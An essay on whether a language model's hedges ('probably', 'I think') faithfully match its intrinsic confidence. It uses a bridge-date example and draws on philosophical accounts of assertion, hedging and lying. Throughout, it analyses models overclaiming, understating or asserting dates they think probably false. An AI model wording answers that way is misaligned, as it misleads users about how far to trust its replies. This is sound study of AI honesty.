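# Matching hedged language to a language model's underlying confidence

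## What does it mean for a hedge to match a model's confidence?

Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, sometimes answer factual questions wrongly. Readers rely on an answer partly according to how sure it sounds, and "1931" sounds surer than "probably 1931". Faithful calibration is the agreement between how sure the wording sounds and how confident the model is in the answer. It matters for honesty as well as usefulness, because a hedge can match the model's confidence even when the claim turns out to be false.

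Suppose someone asks a model when a certain bridge opened, and repeats the question in 20 separate conversations. Twelve replies give 1931 and eight give other years. The bridge actually opened in 1934. The replies vary because the model's words are chosen partly by chance. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) explains that the model computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word, and something like a weighted lottery then picks one.

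A user normally sees only one reply. It might be any of these:

- "1931."
- "Probably 1931."
- "There is a slight chance it was 1931."

All three give the same wrong date. Whether any of them fairly reports the model's confidence is a separate question, and we need to define a few terms to answer it.

### The wording and the state behind it

The first reply is a flat assertion, meaning a claim without any signal of how sure the speaker is, and the other two contain hedges. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) contrasts "Jane left the party" with "Jane left the party, I think". Both sentences present the same proposition, but the second weakens the speaker's commitment to it. Some hedges do this by naming a weak attitude ("I think", "I suspect"), and others by indicating evidence that people usually regard as unreliable ("apparently", "perhaps"). Some qualifiers, such as "frankly",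 are not hedges, because "Frankly, Jane left the party" is blunter than the plain sentence and commits the speaker no less.

The term "epistemic marker" is broader than "hedge" because it also covers strengtheners such as "certainly". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, also treat the absence of any marker as a special marker. That seems right here, because readers also infer how confident the model is from a bare answer such as "1931".

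To compare a reply's wording with a model's confidence, researchers need to put the wording on a numerical scale. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) use decisiveness, the probability a reader would give a claim judging only by the reply. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a reader assigns 1.0 to the flat "1931", 0.6 to "probably" and 0.1 to "a slight chance", though real readers differ.

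The hedge is compared with the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how strongly the model itself favours an answer. One common way to estimate this is to sample repeated answers and count those that contradict the answer in question. Eight of the 20 replies contradict 1931, so the model's intrinsic confidence in 1931 is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. The count depends on meaning rather than exact wording, so "I think it was 1931", "spring 1931" and even the vague "in the early 1930s" all count as consistent with 1931. The figure would be 0.6 whether the eight contradicting replies all named 1934 or each named a different year.

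Some researchers treat this number as the model's credence, which is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (sure the claim is false) to 1 (sure it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident of something and so has a credence of 0.8. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, these researchers infer that its confidence is about 95%. Keeling and Street use this example but are wary of the inference. They argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models mean it literally, and that it is at least plausible that the models have them, but that the evidence so far is inconclusive. They add that even if models do have credences, present techniques may fail to track them.

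So 0.6 is, strictly, a fact about 20 replies. This matters for discussions of honesty, which normally assume a speaker who believes something and either reports it or doesn't. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) offers a more modest reading that doesn't require deciding whether the model has beliefs. An expression of confidence means that the model would likely give the same answer if asked again, and an expression of uncertainty means that it might well give a conflicting one. On that reading, "probably 1931" carries information about the model's behaviour, which anyone can check by asking 20 times.

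A reply is faithful to the extent that the decisiveness of each claim in it matches the model's intrinsic confidence in that claim. The usual score is 1 minus the average gap between the two. "Probably 1931" matches exactly. The flat "1931" overclaims by 0.4, and "There is a slight chance it was 1931" underclaims by 0.5, so the most cautious of the three replies is also the least faithful. A reader of that reply would wrongly suppose that the model heavily favoured other years.

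Liu and Cohan point out that a model might use hedges consistently but not in the way ordinary readers understand them. For example, it might always attach "perhaps" to answers in which its confidence is high. An ordinary reader would take each of those answers as less confident than the model is, but someone who had learned the model's usage could still rely on the word. Liu and Cohan count this as a weaker, model-centred kind of faithfulness, which is coherent and worth testing for. But the person asking about the bridge doesn't know the model's usage, so the relevant measure for that person is how decisive the answer sounds to readers.

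### Three different tests

A reply's wording, the model's internal state and the facts can agree or disagree in any combination. Each of the usual tests measures only some of these relationships.

| Test | What it compares | Result for the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The claim with the world | All three replies fail, since the bridge opened in 1934 |
| Factual calibration | Stated confidence with the share of claims that prove correct | One answer cannot settle it |
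| Faithful calibration | The wording with the model's internal state | "Probably 1931" passes; the other two replies fail |

Accuracy ignores hedges altogether. It takes the date out of the sentence and checks it.

Factual calibration is the older and better-known idea. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that if a calibrated model assigns 90% to its answers, those answers are correct 90% of the time. More exactly, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the answers to which the model assigns probability p must be correct. Because this is a property of a collection of answers, testing whether a model's "probably" is factually calibrated means gathering all the answers that contain it and checking whether about 60% are true. The bridge answer counts as one miss, which is consistent with calibration because about 40% of the answers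 containing a calibrated "probably" should be wrong.

Judging a hedge by whether a single answer is true can reward the wrong wording. The claim that the bridge opened in 1931 is false, so it scores 0 for truth, and "a slight chance" is the wording closest to 0. That reply would therefore look like the best of the three, even though it misdescribes the model's confidence the most.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faithful calibration from this factual kind and argues that models need both. Faithful calibration does apply to individual answers, because each answer has its own wording and its own intrinsic confidence. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so an evaluator who didn't know when the bridge opened could still work out that the unhedged "1931" overstates the model's confidence.

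Writers use "linguistic calibration" and similar phrases in different senses. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, use the term for a match between the doubt or confidence a chatbot expresses and the likelihood that its answer is correct, which is factual calibration in verbal form. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) likewise measures calibration by how well confidence lines up with accuracy across a population of answers. Other writers use similar phrases for a match between expressed confidence and the model's internal state, so readers have to check what the confidence was compared with.

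### How a model can pass one test and fail another

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, puts "probably" in front of every answer, and gets 60 right. Since readers take "probably" to mean a 60% chance, the model's factual calibration is perfect.

Suppose someone samples the model 20 times on each of 100 questions. On fifty of them, 18 of the 20 samples agree with the model's answer, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.9, and 45 of these answers are right. On the other fifty, only 6 samples agree, so its confidence is 0.3, and 15 answers are right. Every "probably", read as 0.6, is therefore off by 0.3. It is too weak for the first fifty answers and too strong for the rest, and the errors cancel in the total.

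The reader can't tell which answers to check. The hedges lack discrimination, the technical term for how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate this in their 2026 paper with a model that assigns 0.6 to everything and is right 60% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated but gives it no discrimination. If the model in the example wrote "almost certainly" on the first fifty answers and "possibly" on the rest, and readers heard those words as 0.9 and 0.3, it would pass both tests and the reader would know which answers to check.

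The same habit of always saying "probably" would give a faithful answer about the bridge, where the intrinsic confidence is 0.6, but only by accident. A single well-fitting hedge is therefore weak evidence that the wording responds to the model's confidence. The evidence gets stronger only when the wording changes as the confidence changes. Lin and colleagues had a related worry about factual calibration, which they call compatible with "a certain kind of dishonesty" because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

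Factual calibration can also require a hedge that misrepresents the model's confidence. In a thought experiment from Yona and colleagues, a model has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels and is very confident of one of them. To be factually calibrated, it would have to hedge that claim heavily, with something like "I think so, but I'm really not sure", even though it is not unsure. Similarly, in the bridge example, if the model's training text had repeated the wrong date many times, all 20 replies might give 1931. An unhedged "1931" would then be faithful to the model's confidence but false. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge can remove them.

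An answer can even be true and unfaithful. Suppose three of the eight dissenting replies gave 1934, and the one reply the user saw was "1934" with no hedge. The date is right, so an accuracy test would give the answer full marks, but the wording expressed far more confidence than the model's intrinsic confidence of 0.15.

Although readers ultimately care about the bridge, the main argument for making faithful calibration a separate goal is that it is more feasible than factual calibration. Factual calibration requires a model to separate its true answers from its false ones, at least roughly. A model that cannot do this can only be calibrated by hedging every answer equally, as in the 100-question example. Intrinsic confidence, by contrast, is in principle available inside the system whatever the facts turn out to be. Yona and colleagues describe mapping it to words as a closed loop that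 requires no information from outside the model.

A faithful report of a model's confidence doesn't help a reader learn when a bridge was built if that confidence has nothing to do with the truth. But if the wording matches the model's intrinsic confidence on every answer, and that confidence matches how often the model is right, then the wording also matches how often the model is right. Faithfulness is the first of these two kinds of calibration and doesn't guarantee the second. How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the model and the subject.

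### Why words, when numbers are available

A model could skip the hedge and write "I am 60% sure it was 1931". Stating confidence as a number in this way is called verbalised numerical confidence, and the number can be faithful or unfaithful just as a word can. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that numbers are precise and unambiguous, and that people can use them in further calculations. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that people interpret phrases like "very likely" in different ways, yet commonly prefer words to numbers when communicating uncertainty.

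There is some reason to prefer words to numbers. Yona and colleagues observe that language can convey where the uncertainty comes from, which a single number cannot. "It depends whether you mean the first train or the official ceremony" and "I don't recall the year" could both accompany a confidence of 0.6, but the reader can resolve the first by asking a clearer question and the second by checking a reference book. Words also suit the way people already talk to these systems. Lin and colleagues have in mind users without technical training who ask how sure the model is of what it just wrote.

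A hedge can also apply to only the uncertain part of a sentence. "The bridge is a steel arch and probably opened in 1931" asserts the structure and hedges the date without interrupting the sentence. Giving a number for every claim on a page would be tiresome to read, and giving one number for the whole page would hide which claim was uncertain. However, readers interpret hedges differently. If the model's confidence in the date is 0.6, "probably" is accurate for a reader who takes it to mean 0.6 but overstates the model's confidence to one who takes it to mean 0.85.

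## What does a speaker claim by saying "probably" or "I think"?

Suppose a speaker is asked when a bridge opened and replies "Probably 1931", but the bridge opened in 1934. Even if every reader took "probably" to mean exactly 0.6, it would still be unclear what the speaker claimed. If the claim is that the bridge opened in 1931, it is false. If the claim is only that the evidence favours 1931, it may well be true. If the reply only expresses the speaker's confidence, it may be neither true nor false. An evaluator needs to know which of these is the case to judge whether the reply was honest.

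Philosophers have studied what human speakers claim by saying "probably" or "I think". Applying their accounts to a chatbot means treating the model's intrinsic confidence of 0.6 like a person's credence, and Keeling and Street warn that this parallel is not yet established.

### What a hedge weakens

Benton and van Elswyk ask what commitment a hedge weakens, how it weakens that commitment, and whether a hedged assertion is still an assertion.

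They argue that a speaker who makes a claim without a hedge is committed to knowing it. Their evidence is how natural certain sentences sound. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine, but "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" sounds odd, because a speaker who knows has no reason to hedge. Without the hedge, "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds almost like a contradiction, though both halves could be true.

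Benton and van Elswyk propose that a speaker's responsibility rises and falls with the epistemic position she presents herself as having, meaning how well placed she is to vouch for the claim. Someone who speaks flatly takes on the responsibility of knowing, but adding the hedge "I guess" reduces this to the responsibility of guessing, which is much easier to meet. They acknowledge that this is a schema. It ranks "1931" above "I think it was 1931" but doesn't settle how much more responsibility the flat version carries.

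Whether a hedged assertion is still an assertion affects whether the speaker has done something wrong. Suppose that asserting requires knowledge and that "Jane, I guess, left the party" is an assertion. The speaker has then broken the rule, even though she said she was guessing. Benton and van Elswyk think this conclusion is mistaken. One way to avoid it is to class hedged statements with guesses and conjectures, as separate kinds of speech act with their own requirements. But there may then be as many kinds of speech act as there are epistemic positions, and Benton and van Elswyk leave the matter open. Either way, it would be a mistake to hold "I think it was 1931" to the standard for a flat "1931".

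### Two uses of "I think"

"I think" can introduce a tentative claim about the world or a report of the speaker's state of mind. Nes's *Assertion, Belief, and 'I believe'-Guarded Affirmation* describes someone who asks why the car won't start and hears "I believe the batteries are flat." That answer is meant to tell the listener about the batteries, and the speaker's belief matters only as evidence about them.

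Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle, in *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, show both uses of "I think" with one example. "I think the talk was about population ethics" answers the question "What was the talk about?" with reduced force, but as a reply to "What do you think the talk was about?" it is an unhedged report of the speaker's opinion.

"Probably" works the same way. In an example from Benton and van Elswyk, one person asks who left the party, another says that Jane probably did, and a third objects, "That's false. Only Jack left the party." The objection is about who left. If the first person had asked who *probably* left, the fitting objection would have been that Jane was unlikely to have left.

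Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* generalises from such cases. A term in a reply to a question hedges if the claim it applies to would answer the question on its own. One test is to put "I don't know, but" in front of the reply. "I don't know, but I think the monstera wilted" is a natural answer to "Which plant wilted?" but a bizarre one to "Do you think the monstera wilted?"

A user who asks when a bridge opened wants to know about the bridge, so the reply "I think it was 1931" gives 1931 as the answer. A user who responds "No, it was 1934" is correcting that answer. The model's developer couldn't reasonably defend the reply by arguing that it only described the model.

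Still, the hedge carries information about the speaker. Nes argues that someone who answers "I believe she came back just after midnight" without believing it has spoken untruly or insincerely, regardless of when she came back. A listener can sensibly ask such a speaker "Why do you believe that?", whereas nobody who hears "I'm afraid we're out of milk" would ask "Why are you afraid?" Nes also considers, without committing to it, the idea that the speaker both affirms that she has the belief and tentatively puts its content forward. If so, "I think it was 1931" can be wrong about the date or about what the speaker believes, and looking up the date would reveal only the first error.

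### What is false when the date is wrong?

"I think it was 1931" both offers an answer and reports a belief. If the year is wrong, the answer is false, but the report can still be true, provided that the model has something like a belief that it was 1931.

The meaning of "probably 1931" is more contested. On one account, the sentence is about the evidence held by, usually, the speaker or a group that includes the speaker. It is true if that evidence makes 1931 likely, even if the bridge turns out to have opened in 1934.

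This account is hard to apply to a model. If the relevant group includes the user, who has a photograph of a plaque dated 1934, then 1931 is not probable on their combined evidence and the reply is false. Even if only the model's evidence counts, its 20 replies show how strongly it favours 1931, which may differ from how well its training text supports that year.

Expressivist accounts avoid this difficulty. Eric Swanson, Seth Yalcin and Sarah Moss have developed different accounts of how a sentence with "probably" can express a degree of confidence without describing a fact in the ordinary way. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* summarises Moss's version, in which a speaker who asserts that something is probably so instructs the hearer to have a credence in it above 0.5. Moss allows that the same sentence can sometimes be about a body of evidence instead.

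On a purely expressivist reading, the opening date cannot make "Probably 1931" false, because the reply doesn't describe the opening. The reply can still misrepresent the speaker. It matches an intrinsic confidence of 0.6, but at 0.3 it would express a credence the model didn't have. Checking for this mismatch is close to the test used in faithful calibration. The evidence-based account is stricter, because a reply could match the model's confidence perfectly and still be false if the evidence didn't support that confidence.

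The threshold of 0.5 is doubtful. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, imagine a five-way election in which Joe has a 45% chance of winning and his nearest rival has 25%. "Probably Joe" is a natural answer to "Who will win?", and they suggest that "probably" marks the speaker's best guess. If nine of the model's 20 replies had given 1931 and the other eleven had each named a different year, "Probably 1931" might still have been acceptable at 0.45.

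In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk separates the answer a hedged sentence puts forward from the epistemic position it signals. In the bridge example, "Probably 1931" puts forward a false date but may accurately signal that the date is only probable for the speaker. This analysis seems the most useful for judging honesty because it explains why the user can correct the reply without accusing the model of misrepresenting itself.

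### Is it a fault to leave the hedge out?

The unhedged "1931" is harder to excuse, at least if asserting something requires knowing it. The best-known defender of this requirement, called the knowledge norm of assertion, is the philosopher Timothy Williamson. According to Benton and van Elswyk, he reasons that anyone who does something that requires authority presents herself as having it, and that a speaker has the authority to assert something only if she knows it.

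The unhedged answer "1931" breaks this norm because the date is wrong, and nobody can know a falsehood. It would presumably have broken the norm even if the date had been right, since a confidence of 0.6 seems too low for knowledge.

Two features of conversation support the norm. People often respond to a flat statement by asking "How do you know?", which presupposes that the speaker knows. And a speaker who says "It opened in 1931, but I don't know that it did" seems to take back the claim while making it.

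Mandelkern and Dorst argue that people properly assert things at much lower levels of confidence. In one of their examples, Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food to dinner and 25% likely that he will bring Chinese. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says "He'll bring Indian", which seems fine. Mandelkern and Dorst also accept an answer given at 25% confidence. If Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each, they accept "It'll be Claire" as an answer to "Who do you think is going to win the lottery?"

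In their view, a speaker should say what she believes, and what she believes is her best guess about the question. A good guess balances accuracy against informativeness. "The bridge opened in the twentieth century" is more likely to be true than "The bridge opened in 1931", but it doesn't much help someone who wants the year.

Those examples concern the future, where listeners expect uncertainty. The example closest to the bridge is about the past. A game-show contestant says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started, except that it was in the 1700s. The host tells her to guess, and she answers, "The war started in 1760." Mandelkern and Dorst consider this a perfectly good answer, although everyone has just heard that she doesn't know. The war began in 1756, so if they are right, a flat assertion can be proper even when it is false and the speaker doesn't know whether it is true.

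The same example weakens the argument from "but I don't know". The contestant may say that she doesn't know and then give a year. But she can't say in one sentence that the year is 1760 and that she doesn't know whether that is right. If the combined sentence were bad because she lacks knowledge, the guess alone should be just as bad. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest instead that speakers must act as if they were certain while making an assertion, but admit that they can't explain why such a rule would exist.

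Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that the contestant is guessing and Liam is predicting, not asserting. Mandelkern and Dorst object that this reply makes the norm true by definition, unless defenders can identify assertions without appealing to the norm.

Hedges provide a better argument for the norm. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle point out that "I believe the talk was about population ethics" is weaker than the same claim without "I believe". If a flat assertion required only reasonable belief, adding "I reasonably believe" would not weaken it, because the speaker would be committed to just as much either way.

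Mandelkern and Dorst explain such contrasts by saying that "I think" suggests the speaker doesn't know, whereas the unhedged sentence leaves this open. But van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle also consider "The talk was about population ethics, or so I think, at least," which leaves open whether the speaker knows and still sounds to them like a hedge. The example favours the knowledge norm, though like most of the evidence on both sides, it depends on a few philosophers' judgments about how sentences sound.

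The two sides are closer on the bridge example than they first appear. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that the standard for assertion varies with the situation, and that a witness under oath shouldn't just say whatever she thinks. They discuss someone who urgently needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open. A speaker who isn't sure shouldn't answer "It's open", but may say "I think it's open", because the person asking needs to know whether the speaker knows.

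A user who asks a chatbot for a date and plans to rely on it is in much the same situation, so on either view a model with 0.6 confidence is at fault if it leaves out the hedge. The views differ when an evaluator tells the model to give only a year. An unhedged "1931" would then resemble the contestant's guess, and on the weaker view of assertion it would not be a fault.

### What the hearer may believe, and what the speaker answers for

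In *Hedged testimony*, Van Elswyk explains what hedges are for by imagining a community whose members cannot hedge. Anyone who lacked knowledge would have to stay silent or pretend to know. Hedges let people share what they merely suspect while warning listeners how weak their epistemic position is.

Van Elswyk proposes a single rule for flat and hedged statements, the positional norm, which says that a speaker should use a sentence only if they occupy the epistemic position it signals. A flat sentence signals knowledge, so here the rule, like the knowledge norm, requires the speaker to know that what they say is true. "I think the bridge opened in 1931" requires the speaker to think so. "It probably opened in 1931" requires that date to be probable for the speaker, which it can be even though the bridge opened in 1934.

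Testimony alone justifies a hearer in holding an attitude no stronger than the position the speaker signalled. "It's possible that it was 1931" doesn't justify believing it. "It was 1931, I believe" does, in van Elswyk's view, and "Probably 1931" justifies raising her credence. A hearer with other evidence may go further. For example, if she has learned that a friend says "probably" even when he knows, she can reasonably take his "probably" as expressing knowledge.

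According to van Elswyk, a speaker who hedges is responsible for being in the position they signal, but not for the truth of the claim. "How do you know?" is therefore a fair response to "1931" but not to "Probably 1931", where the listener should ask why that year is probable. A speaker who cannot answer that question can be blamed even if the date turns out to be right.

A hedge also affects people who pass the claim on. Suppose a chatbot answers "Probably 1931" and a student writes in an essay that the bridge opened in 1931. If her teacher asks how she knows, she can't refer the question to the chatbot, because its answer didn't signal knowledge. She is responsible for the confidence she added by dropping "probably". If she had kept the word, she could have referred the teacher to the chatbot for the grounds.

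The positional norm, however, forbids speakers to signal a stronger position than they have but allows them to signal a weaker one. A speaker whose confidence is 0.6 can say "It's possible that it was 1931" without violating the norm, because whatever is probable is also possible. A measure of faithful calibration would penalise that reply for underclaiming if readers took it to express a confidence well below 0.6. Van Elswyk agrees that such a reply can mislead, since it suggests that the speaker can't make a stronger claim, but treats this as a matter for other norms.

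Speakers can also hedge strategically, weakening their claims to avoid blame or to keep the peace. The listener then misses the justification that the speaker could have given for a firmer belief. Van Elswyk notes that such hedging is very hard to catch, because the speaker can nearly always say that she really was unsure. With a model, an evaluator can at least repeat the question 20 times and see whether the answers vary as much as the hedge suggests.

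## Is a hedged claim honest when it turns out false?

A speaker who says "Probably 1931" about a bridge that opened in 1934 has given the wrong date. Whether she was dishonest depends on what she believed when she said it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement one believes to be false, with the intention that the person addressed believe it.

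On this definition, a lie can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes his comrade is somewhere else, so he is lying, even though the comrade happens to be there. Conversely, someone who sincerely says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction is not lying, even if the weapons turn out not to exist. Marsili writes in *Lying and Insincerity* that "sincerity is measured against the mind, not against the world," and adds that ordinary people also tend to classify insincere statements as lies even when they happen to be true.

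So the wrong date alone is not evidence of dishonesty. But the standard definition assumes that a speaker either believes a claim or disbelieves it, and someone who is 60% confident that the date is 1931 does neither outright.

### Credences between belief and disbelief

Kermit has a credence of 0.25 that there are chocolate cookies in the jar, and he tells Elmo that there are. Marsili uses this example in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* to show that the standard definition of lying leaves out some apparent lies. Kermit seems to be lying, but he doesn't fully believe that what he said is false.

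Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, considers two ways to repair the definition, both from the philosopher Thomas Carson. One requires a liar to think the claim is at least probably false. Marsili objects with an example in which Erwin asks Niels whether Erwin's cat is dead. Niels knows how much Erwin loves the cat and says no, although his credence that it is dead is 0.6. If "probably" means a credence of about 0.75 or more, Niels hasn't lied, and it's hard to see why the threshold should be set there.

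Carson's other suggestion, that a liar need only fail to believe the claim, is too broad. Marsili describes a politician who doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for but tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. He has no idea whether this is true. Marsili classes the remark as bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

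Marsili's own proposal is the comparative insincerity condition, under which a liar must be more confident that the claim is false than that it is true, so her credence in it must be below 0.5. Kermit and Niels both meet the condition. The politician doesn't, and neither does a speaker who answers "1931" without hedging when her credence is 0.6. Marsili doubts that anyone can feel the difference between 0.49 and 0.51, and so treats the boundary as blurred and the lies furthest below it as the clearest.

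Hedges complicate this, because a hedged sentence can also express a degree of belief. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* treats insincerity as a significant discrepancy between the degree of belief a speaker has and the degree her sentence expresses. If a political leader is 0.75 confident that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, then "Certainly Iraq has them" (which expresses a confidence of 1) and "Perhaps Iraq has them" (which expresses 0.5) are both off by 0.25. Yet most people would judge "certainly" more harshly.

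Marsili's explanation is that epistemic markers both indicate how confident the speaker is and set how firmly she commits herself to the claim. Saying "certainly" strengthens the commitment, so misusing the word is a more serious breach. A speaker who says "perhaps" may commit herself to so little that she hasn't asserted anything.

A lie requires both enough insincerity and enough commitment, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Two of Marsili's examples from 2014 show this. In the first, Pablo is certain that it isn't raining in Madrid, but tells Carmen, "Maybe it is raining in Madrid." If Carmen later complains, Pablo can reply that he only raised a possibility. Marsili calls his remark misleading but not a lie. In the second, Pablo has no idea about the weather and says that it is definitely raining. He is guessing or bullshitting rather than lying, because he doesn't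 think his claim is probably false.

According to Marsili, a claim hedged with "probably" can still be a lie. For example, a leader who says that certain weapons probably exist, while convinced that they don't, is lying.

This treatment assumes that a marker expresses the speaker's confidence and isn't part of what she claims. If "Certainly it's raining" meant "I am certain that it's raining", a speaker who said it with a credence of 0.9 would be saying something she knew was false. Even a slight misuse of a marker would then be a lie, which is one of Marsili's reasons for denying that markers usually work this way.

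### Lying as a risk to the listener

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, ties the blame for lying to the harm done by inaccurate credences. People act on their credences, and inaccurate ones tend to stop them getting what they want. A rational speaker regards her own credence as the most accurate one available to her, since otherwise she would change it. So she must expect a listener's credence to become less accurate if it moves away from hers. Krauss calls this expected loss of accuracy "expected epistemic damage", and proposes that a speaker lies only if she expects a listener who trusts her to suffer such damage.

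In Krauss's main example, a speaker has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and says that it won't. That credence may be too weak to count as believing that it will rain, in which case she hasn't lied under the standard definition of lying. But her statement seems to be wrong for the same reason an ordinary lie is.

For example, if the listener's credence in rain drops from 0.5 to 0.2 when he hears the forecast, its distance from the speaker's credence of 0.6 grows from 0.1 to 0.4. Under squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, the damage the speaker expects is 0.4² − 0.1² = 0.15. If she had been certain of rain, the expected damage from the same drop would have been 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39. The two statements differ in how much damage the speaker expects, and Krauss sees no reason to call only one of them a lie. Doing so would be like defining theft as taking at least $100 worth of property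 and then having to explain why taking $40 worth is something else.

Marsili's condition also makes this speaker a liar, because she thinks rain is more likely than not. The two accounts differ when a speaker thinks her claim is only slightly more likely to be true than false. In another of Krauss's examples, a speaker has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and asserts it without hedging to a listener whose credence is 0.5. The listener assumes she is much surer than she is and raises his credence to 0.8. Judged by her own credence, his has gone from almost exactly right to much too high. Krauss argues that she is blameworthy in just the way liars are, though neither the standard definition nor Marsili's counts her as one.

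The speaker's own confidence in the claim matters here. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer point out in *Lying, more or less* that if a listener's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a speaker whose own confidence is 0.55 would consider the listener worse off, but a speaker at 0.7 would consider the listener better off.

Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, gives three counterexamples to Krauss:

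- The speaker is certain that a claim is true, knows that the listener is certain it is false, and tells him it is false. This is plainly a lie, but the listener's credence can't get any worse.
- Everything is the same except that the listener is only 90% sure that the claim is false. Now his credence can get worse, so Krauss's condition is met, although the speaker is doing what she did before.
- Both people have a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and the speaker asserts it, expecting the listener to become slightly surer. She is trying to tell the truth, but she expects to move him away from 0.8, so Krauss's explanation makes her blameworthy for the same reason as a liar.

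Benton notes that Marsili's condition gives the intuitive verdict in all three cases.

Marsili's reply to Krauss separates defining lies from explaining why lying is wrong. Intuitions about an unhedged claim made with 0.51 confidence are weak, so that example shouldn't decide the definition. For Marsili, a lie is wrong because it breaks a norm of sincerity, and the breach is more serious the surer the speaker is that the claim is false. Most lies are also wrong as attempts to deceive, and Marsili uses Krauss's idea of expected epistemic damage as a rough measure of how wrong they are in that respect.

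This division is useful for chatbots because an overconfident answer can harm a user even if nobody would call it a lie. Trpin and colleagues simulated a listener trying to work out which of 11 differently weighted coins a magician was tossing, while the magician made misleading predictions. Their results suggest that lies told with partial confidence do more long-term damage than outright lies, because they come true more often and the listener is slower to stop trusting the liar.

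### Four wrong answers about the bridge

In *Gradual Lies*, a 2026 conference abstract, Jung proposes that lying comes in degrees. The degree of a lie is the degree of the assertion minus the degree of the belief. "I think" lowers the degree of an assertion and "I swear" raises it.

Jung argues against Krauss that bald-faced lies, which fool nobody, don't leave anyone worse off. This objection seems weaker than Benton's, because Krauss's condition is only about what would happen *if* the listener trusted the speaker.

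Jung's subtraction requires assertions and beliefs to be measured on the same scale. The simplest way is to measure a reply's strength by its decisiveness, with 1.0 for a flat "1931", 0.6 for "probably" and 0.3 for "possibly". In the table below, the listener starts with a credence of 0.5 in 1931 and adopts the credence the reply expresses. The bridge opened in 1934 in every case. The third column applies Marsili's condition to the date, the fourth Krauss's and the fifth Jung's.

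| Reply | Speaker's credence in 1931 | Thinks 1931 more likely false than true? | Listener's distance from the speaker's credence | Strength of reply minus credence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably 1931" | 0.6 | No | Falls from 0.1 to 0 | 0 | Honest mistake |
| "1931" | 0.6 | No | Rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 | Overclaiming |
| "Probably 1931" | 0.2 | Yes | Rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 | Lie |
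| "Possibly 1931" | 0.95 | No | Rises from 0.45 to 0.65 | −0.65 | Misleading understatement |

On all three accounts, a speaker who says "Probably 1931" with a credence of 0.6 is honest even if the year turns out to be wrong, because she reported her credence accurately. She may have reached that credence carelessly, but that would be a fault in her thinking, not her honesty. Krauss's verdict, however, depends on how the listener understands "probably". If the speaker knows that he takes it to mean 0.85, she expects to leave his credence 0.25 away from hers, further than it was at the start.

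The accounts disagree about a speaker who flatly answers "1931" with 0.6 confidence. Under Marsili's condition, the answer isn't a lie, because the speaker thinks 1931 is more likely than not. Trpin and colleagues would call it intentional misleading, or "partial truth-telling" if she doesn't mean to deceive. But the answer meets Krauss's condition, and on Krauss's view the speaker is to blame for the same reason as a liar. Calling the fault "overclaiming" leaves open whether it is a lie.

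"Probably 1931" at 0.2 confidence is the clearest lie of the four, but calling it a lie assumes that hedged claims are assertions, because a liar has to assert something. Benton and van Elswyk left open whether hedged claims are assertions or should be classed with guesses. If they are guesses, the reply is insincere but not a lie. The reply could also count as a lie about the probability rather than the date. Trpin and colleagues observe that a forecaster who believes the chance of sun is 70% but announces 50% has lied in the traditional sense, because he has stated a chance he doesn't believe in.

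Under Krauss's condition, whether the speaker lied depends on the listener's starting credence. If he had started at 0.9, trusting her would have brought him down to 0.6, closer to her own credence of 0.2, so she would not have lied to him. She would have lied to a listener who started at 0.5, because trusting her would have moved him further from her credence. Krauss accepts a similar result for a speaker who corrects an overconfident friend by denying a claim she somewhat believes. The result is strange for a chatbot, which would be lying to some users and not others with the same sentence.

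On Jung's proposal, saying "1931" flatly with a credence of 0.6 and saying "Probably 1931" with a credence of 0.2 are lies of equal degree. A measure of faithful calibration would also give them the same score, since both leave the listener equally far from the speaker's credence. But the second speaker seems clearly less honest in a way the size of that gap doesn't show, because she recommends a date she thinks is probably wrong, while the first speaker recommends the date she thinks most likely to be right.

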